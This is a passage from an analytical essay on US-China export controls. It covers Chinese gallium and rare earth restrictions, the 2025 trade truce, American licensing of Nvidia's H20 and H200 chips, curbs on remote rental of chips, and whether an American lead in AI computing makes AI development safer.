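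Nine days later MOFCOM issued six announcements covering more rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, battery materials and synthetic diamonds. The most far-reaching applied to goods made outside China. A covered part worth $1,000 would need a Chinese licence to move between two foreign countries if it contained $1 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. Pillsbury, a law firm, compares this to the American foreign direct product rule and says only that the measures "may have been" a response to the affiliates rule. Six detailed announcements in nine days suggest that MOFCOM had drafted at least some of them earlier and was waiting for an occasion to issue them.

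Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and lowered tariffs. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended the clause banning gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. It also promised to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl ingredients. The White House said China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM's announcements after the summit did not mention general licences.

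The affiliates rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but BIS postponed it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On the day that notice appeared, MOFCOM extended the pause on its October rules until 10 January as well, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments had held trade talks in New York and Washington in September.

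On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, but only to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quoted a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who called this a sign of "continued goodwill". The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

| American step | Chinese step | Chinese measure in December 2026 |
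|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022, later joined by Japan and the Netherlands | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | In force |
| Wider chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Wider chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on dual-use sales to the US military | In force |
| Tariffs of April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
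| Affiliates rule, September 2025 (suspended to 10 January 2027) | Rare earth rules of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

### Gallium after the truce

Suspending the ban has done little for American buyers. Hart and Funaiole found in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that the price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than triple its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. The gap between the two prices should have narrowed if Chinese gallium were reaching the world market again.

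Figures for the volume of trade are less reliable. Hart and Funaiole read Chinese customs data as showing that exports of unwrought gallium fell 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring. Asian Metal, also citing customs statistics, reports in its *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* that exports of gallium metal rose 20.6 per cent that year. The two figures may cover different products. The price gap makes a severe shortage more believable, although stockpiling by nervous buyers could explain part of the gap.

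China's share of US unwrought gallium imports fell from about 38 per cent in 2022 to less than 5 per cent in 2025, while total imports rose. Most of the metal now comes from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. These suppliers produce little gallium from ore. Their plants recycle scrap from chip manufacturing, and the gallium in that scrap generally came from China. Some suppliers also smuggle gallium. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese sellers were mislabelling it and shipping it through third countries.

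Before the ban, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar et al., 2024), a study for the USGS, estimated that a complete cut-off would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, within a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium alone accounts for $3.1 billion of the central estimate. CSIS's figure of $8 billion for a gallium embargo corresponds to the study's high-impact case.

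The estimate assumes that China stops its net exports to every country for one year. Using data from 2021 and 2022, and allowing for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, the study finds that the gallium available outside China would fall by 39.5 per cent. The price would then rise until demand fell by the same share. The elasticity of demand is −0.53, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about half a per cent. The price would therefore rise to (1 − 0.395)^(1/−0.53), or about 2.6, times its old level. The price of germanium would rise only 26 per cent, because other countries have larger stocks of it and produce more.

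Nassar and colleagues traced the shortage through tables of what some 400 American industries buy from one another. They assumed that the United States would lose the same share of its supply as every other country outside China, and that industries would try to keep their old trading patterns. Higher prices caused only 6 per cent of the economic loss from the gallium shortage. Nearly all the rest came from goods that companies could no longer make, since a chip is worth far more than the gallium in it.

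The actual price has risen well above the model's prediction. According to CSIS, the May 2025 price of $687 was more than two and a half times the pre-control level, which makes the April 2026 record more than six times the pre-control level. However, the model covers only one year, and price has little effect on its total. A more serious limit is that GDP is a poor measure of military harm. The predicted gallium loss is about 0.013 per cent of the American economy, but a single THAAD missile defence battery needs roughly 77 kilograms of gallium. Hart and Funaiole cite public reports that Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed several of these systems in early 2026.

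### The American search for other suppliers

Washington has responded to this dependence much as Beijing responded to its own, by spending public money on substitutes. It has launched Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals, and the Pentagon is investing in gallium plants at home and abroad. Hart and Funaiole do not expect these plants to reach full capacity before mid-2027. Stockpiling is an awkward remedy in the meantime, because large government purchases in a tight market push the price up further and gallium keeps for only about a year.

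Gallium is plentiful. CSIS lists planned output of 50 tonnes a year in Greece and up to 40 tonnes each in Australia, Quebec and Germany. Together these projects would produce at most 170 tonnes a year, about 24 per cent of current world supply. Producing gallium outside China looks much easier than building a rival to ASML's lithography machines, but the business case is weak. Gallium would bring an alumina refinery a tiny fraction of its revenue, and China could flood the market and eliminate a newcomer's profit. One company planning a plant in Texas has therefore been negotiating guaranteed minimum prices with its buyer.

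Chinese controls help foreign gallium producers less reliably than American controls help Chinese toolmakers, because gallium prices stay high only while Beijing restricts supply. Investors considering a new plant must take into account that MOFCOM suspends the ban for two months at a time and that the price could collapse if exports resumed. Unless governments support foreign producers, this uncertainty may protect China's monopoly better than a permanent ban would.

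### Spiral or bargaining

On one reading, these moves form a spiral. Washington protects its lead in chips, which leaves China exposed. Beijing uses its control over minerals, which leaves American weapons production exposed, and each government then seeks more protection. On the other reading, the two governments are bargaining, with Beijing having built up a threat so that it could trade it away, and its power to retaliate has restrained Washington and steadied relations.

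Both readings predict that Chinese restrictions will follow American ones, so the order of events cannot show which is correct. China had also used mineral exports to apply pressure before the American chip controls. According to CSIS, it withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute more than a decade earlier. In 2020 it passed the export control law that is the legal basis for the later measures.

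Beijing's choice of which measures to suspend is better evidence of its motives. MOFCOM suspended the general ban in return for a delay to a rule about corporate ownership, which suggests that the ban was largely a bargaining tool. A government that feared what American forces would do with its gallium would hardly have released the metal on those terms. MOFCOM has never suspended the ban on sales to military users. That ban fits the security motive much better, and it resembles the narrow American ban of 2015 on processors for Chinese military supercomputers.

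Washington's behaviour also supports the bargaining account, but only from late 2025. The United States did not back down over the gallium licences of 2023 or the ban of 2024. It did so in response to the rare earth rules, when BIS suspended the affiliates rule about six weeks after publishing it. The rare earth rules probably had more effect because they threatened more damage. Rare earth shortages could stop car factories, while the gallium ban affected a smaller group of firms. The deal also covered tariffs and soybeans, so nobody outside the talks can say how much the minerals influenced the outcome.

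In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but extended the suspension of the gallium ban eight days after the rule came out. This counts against a simple spiral, in which Beijing would have hit back, although Beijing has promised to retaliate against such curbs and may yet do so. The episode also counts against the stronger claim that China's leverage now holds Washington back, because BIS issued the rule anyway.

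The missing gallium is harder to interpret. Hart and Funaiole offer four explanations: overloaded licensing officials, worry about military use, a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep leverage over Washington. A backlog should shrink with time, so by May 2026 it was a weak explanation. Favouring Chinese manufacturers would mean restricting exports to every foreign buyer, but AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, generally received permits for Asia and Europe and none for the United States. That leaves military worry and leverage. AXT says China treats its American customers as dual-use, which fits the military explanation. Leverage would be the better explanation if approvals rose and fell with the trade talks regardless of what the customer made.

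AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quoted Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, as saying of Beijing's promises that "they'll do it step by step". It also reported that rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. By holding back some concessions, Beijing keeps something to offer or withhold if Washington takes a harder line.

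Bargaining therefore explains the truce better than the spiral model does. Both sides eased their restrictions and relations calmed, but neither reassured the other. Each held back because the other could hurt it, which is closer to mutual deterrence. The spiral model better explains what the two governments are doing during the truce. China is building chip factories and the United States is paying for gallium plants, and each project, if it succeeds, will remove one of the threats that now restrain the two sides.

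## Loosening the controls in 2025, tightening them in 2026

The spiral and deterrence models predict different Chinese responses to looser chip controls. The spiral model assumes China is acting out of fear, so it should feel safer and put less effort into replacing American chips, while the deterrence model assumes China is ambitious and should take the concessions and ask for more. The Trump administration relaxed the controls several times between May 2025 and January 2026, then tightened them later in 2026, so both predictions can be compared with what Beijing did.

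### The H20, the H200 and the January rule

The first control to be dropped was the AI Diffusion Rule, which had barely begun to apply. The outgoing Biden administration had issued it in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

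Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The chip scores about 2,400 on the BIS scale of processing power, half the 4,800 that requires a licence, but its fast memory suits it to generating answers. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even this chip needed a licence, and sales stopped. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China.

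In December 2025 Trump cleared a much stronger chip, the H200, but kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell line off limits, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. The legal change followed on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The limits sit just above the specifications of the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

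- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

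BIS applies the cap to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have a cap of zero, so the rule gives Nvidia no reason to design another one.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for selling chips to China, telling CNBC that the country should get enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Events in previous years give this some support. Chinese chipmakers gained customers when Nvidia retreated, so they ought to lose some when it returns. Programmers who can keep using Nvidia's CUDA software also have less reason to put up with Huawei's.

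Bresnick replies that China can import chips while developing its own. Chinese leaders know that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and a pause doesn't change that, so they will keep subsidising their own industry whatever Nvidia sells. Meanwhile, the imported chips help Chinese companies train better models. Bresnick thinks China's rare earth controls frightened Washington into giving up a lasting technological advantage for short-term calm.

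Part of the harm from loosening the controls is military. Bresnick cites a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents in which DeepSeek, a company that trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly. China's military also tries to buy American chips, probably through third-party distributors. Bresnick concedes that some of what it wants, such as software that recognises targets in images, does not need advanced chips.

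The reply is convincing about subsidies but less so about customers, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys could be an order Huawei loses. Selling H200s might therefore have slowed Chinese chipmakers if Beijing had let companies buy freely.

### How Beijing used its own veto

Soon after the United States agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that China also wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. This demand fits the deterrence model, in which concessions invite further demands, but it could also be ordinary bargaining.

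The H200 took longer to reach China. The Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had still not allowed any imports by mid-June 2026. In July it told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the same month that shipments so far were "trivial". Larger deliveries began in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. By then both governments were licensing the chip, the United States for export and China for import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

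Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*), so American reluctance does not explain the delay.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Either government could have caused the halt, since each had to approve every sale. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, but they mattered more to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which have roughly a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

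Beijing also kept pressing companies to buy Chinese. Bresnick reports that it told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their tools at home. Officials wanted AI companies to use domestic chips for running models, and considered H200s only for advanced research and development. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. These quotas undercut Lutnick's argument because they reserve customers for Huawei however good the American product is.

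### A weak test

Washington's easing of the controls was poor reassurance, so the fact that Beijing carried on as before is weaker evidence against the spiral model than it first appears. One reason is that the easing was only partial. It left in place the controls on lithography and high-bandwidth memory, where China's shortages are worst. A country that fears being cut off from chipmaking machines gains little security from permission to buy finished chips.

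The policy was also easy to reverse. Washington had stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within about three months, and BIS could return to a presumption of denial by publishing another rule. A Chinese company that rebuilt its systems around the H200 would have been relying on American policy staying the same, and even a government that was only being cautious would have warned it not to.

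The easing was also part of a bargain. If Washington relented because it feared losing rare earths, Beijing learned that its leverage worked, but not whether Washington's intentions were benign. The 15 per cent payment made the H20 look like a source of revenue, and Lutnick had said the purpose of selling was to keep China dependent, which Beijing was trying to escape. Even a government that wanted only security could have responded as China did. The episode shows only that Beijing will not trade its self-reliance programme for access that Washington can withdraw.

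### Renting chips abroad

While the H200 licences remained unsettled, Chinese companies had another legal source of American computing power. They could rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). The chips never entered China, so nothing was exported there. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models this way. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, was selling such access to Chinese companies.

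BIS first dealt with chips that Chinese companies owned abroad, reminding exporters on 31 May 2026 that sales to these companies' foreign units had needed a licence since November 2023 (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). MOFCOM objected that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls, but it announced no retaliation in the remarks reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

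The rule on renting followed on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It restricts renting by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the customers are companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies.

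"Significant" means chips with a combined score of more than 12 million. About 760 H200s are enough, or about 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, which score around 36,000 each. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so the threshold leaves room for small customers but not for a Chinese company training such a model. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. An operator also needs a licence before switching chips bought for other customers to Chinese customers above the threshold.

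The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them to China. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. Data centres that already rent above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any operator that will want Nvidia's next chips.

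In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The Treasury had led the 2025 trade talks with Beijing, so hawkish officials were hardly acting without the negotiators' knowledge. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave a broader purpose in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably conclude that Moolenaar had given the real purpose.

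China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" at a briefing (Xinhua, 2026). MOFCOM said the rule deviated from what the two leaders had agreed, asked for talks, and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It had apparently not carried out the threat by early December. Beijing has reasons to wait, since the trade truce runs until 10 January and the deadline for existing data centres is more than five weeks after that. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two presidents to meet again in Miami in December.

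### Computing power and the gap between models

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in its dataset and China had 15 per cent. The data are from early 2025 and cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. The gap in new production is even wider, since Huawei adds only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

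These comparisons leave out much of what Chinese companies use. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Prosecutors occasionally provide firmer numbers. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Chinese companies also use rented chips that are counted in other countries' totals.

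The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. On 3 December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi was then the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. His figure combines scores from many benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

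Whether the controls failed depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money, so Chinese laboratories might otherwise have caught up or gone ahead. Some of their success also came from smuggled, rented or licensed American chips, which is a reason to doubt the enforcement of the controls but suggests that the chips matter a great deal.

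A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Following a proven method takes fewer resources than discovering it, so a laboratory with fewer chips can stay close behind. But serving hundreds of millions of users or running large teams of AI agents takes computing power for every answer, which makes a chip shortage harder to hide. Raschka's figure also leaves out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released. When models are improving quickly, they can progress a lot in three months.

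Even so, the controls have not achieved Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible", or the commanding lead in models that some supporters promised. After four years of controls, China's best public model is a few months behind. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and proposes combining narrower restrictions with investment at home. If controls can only delay China, much depends on how the United States uses the time.

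### Does a lead make AI safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of a few weeks would force it to rush. By contrast, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that a race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety, and that even talking about AI as a race makes it harder for the competitors to cooperate.

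A simple model shows how both could be right. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

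Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions whenever the leader's safety level, *s*, exceeds Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if that ratio is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20 per cent, but if whatever doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the chance would return to 60 per cent.

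Chip controls may well both hold Chinese developers back and increase enmity between the two governments, since Beijing calls the controls containment. The model can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because nobody has measured enmity between governments in its units. It also treats each country as a single team, while the United States has several companies competing with one another. The leading American company's closest rival may be another American company, in which case holding China back does not widen its lead over that rival.

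The controls have not prevented the two governments from talking about AI. Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* reported that the leaders launched AI talks in Washington in September 2026, and Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that they went further in Shenzhen, three days after BIS announced the rule on renting. Talks require little of either side, but an agreement to limit what either country builds would be much harder to reach, because each would have to know how many chips the other had. Smuggling makes chips harder to count. The licensing rules, which require sellers to report who uses their chips, could make counting easier if Beijing stopped seeing the reports as just a way to cut off its supply.
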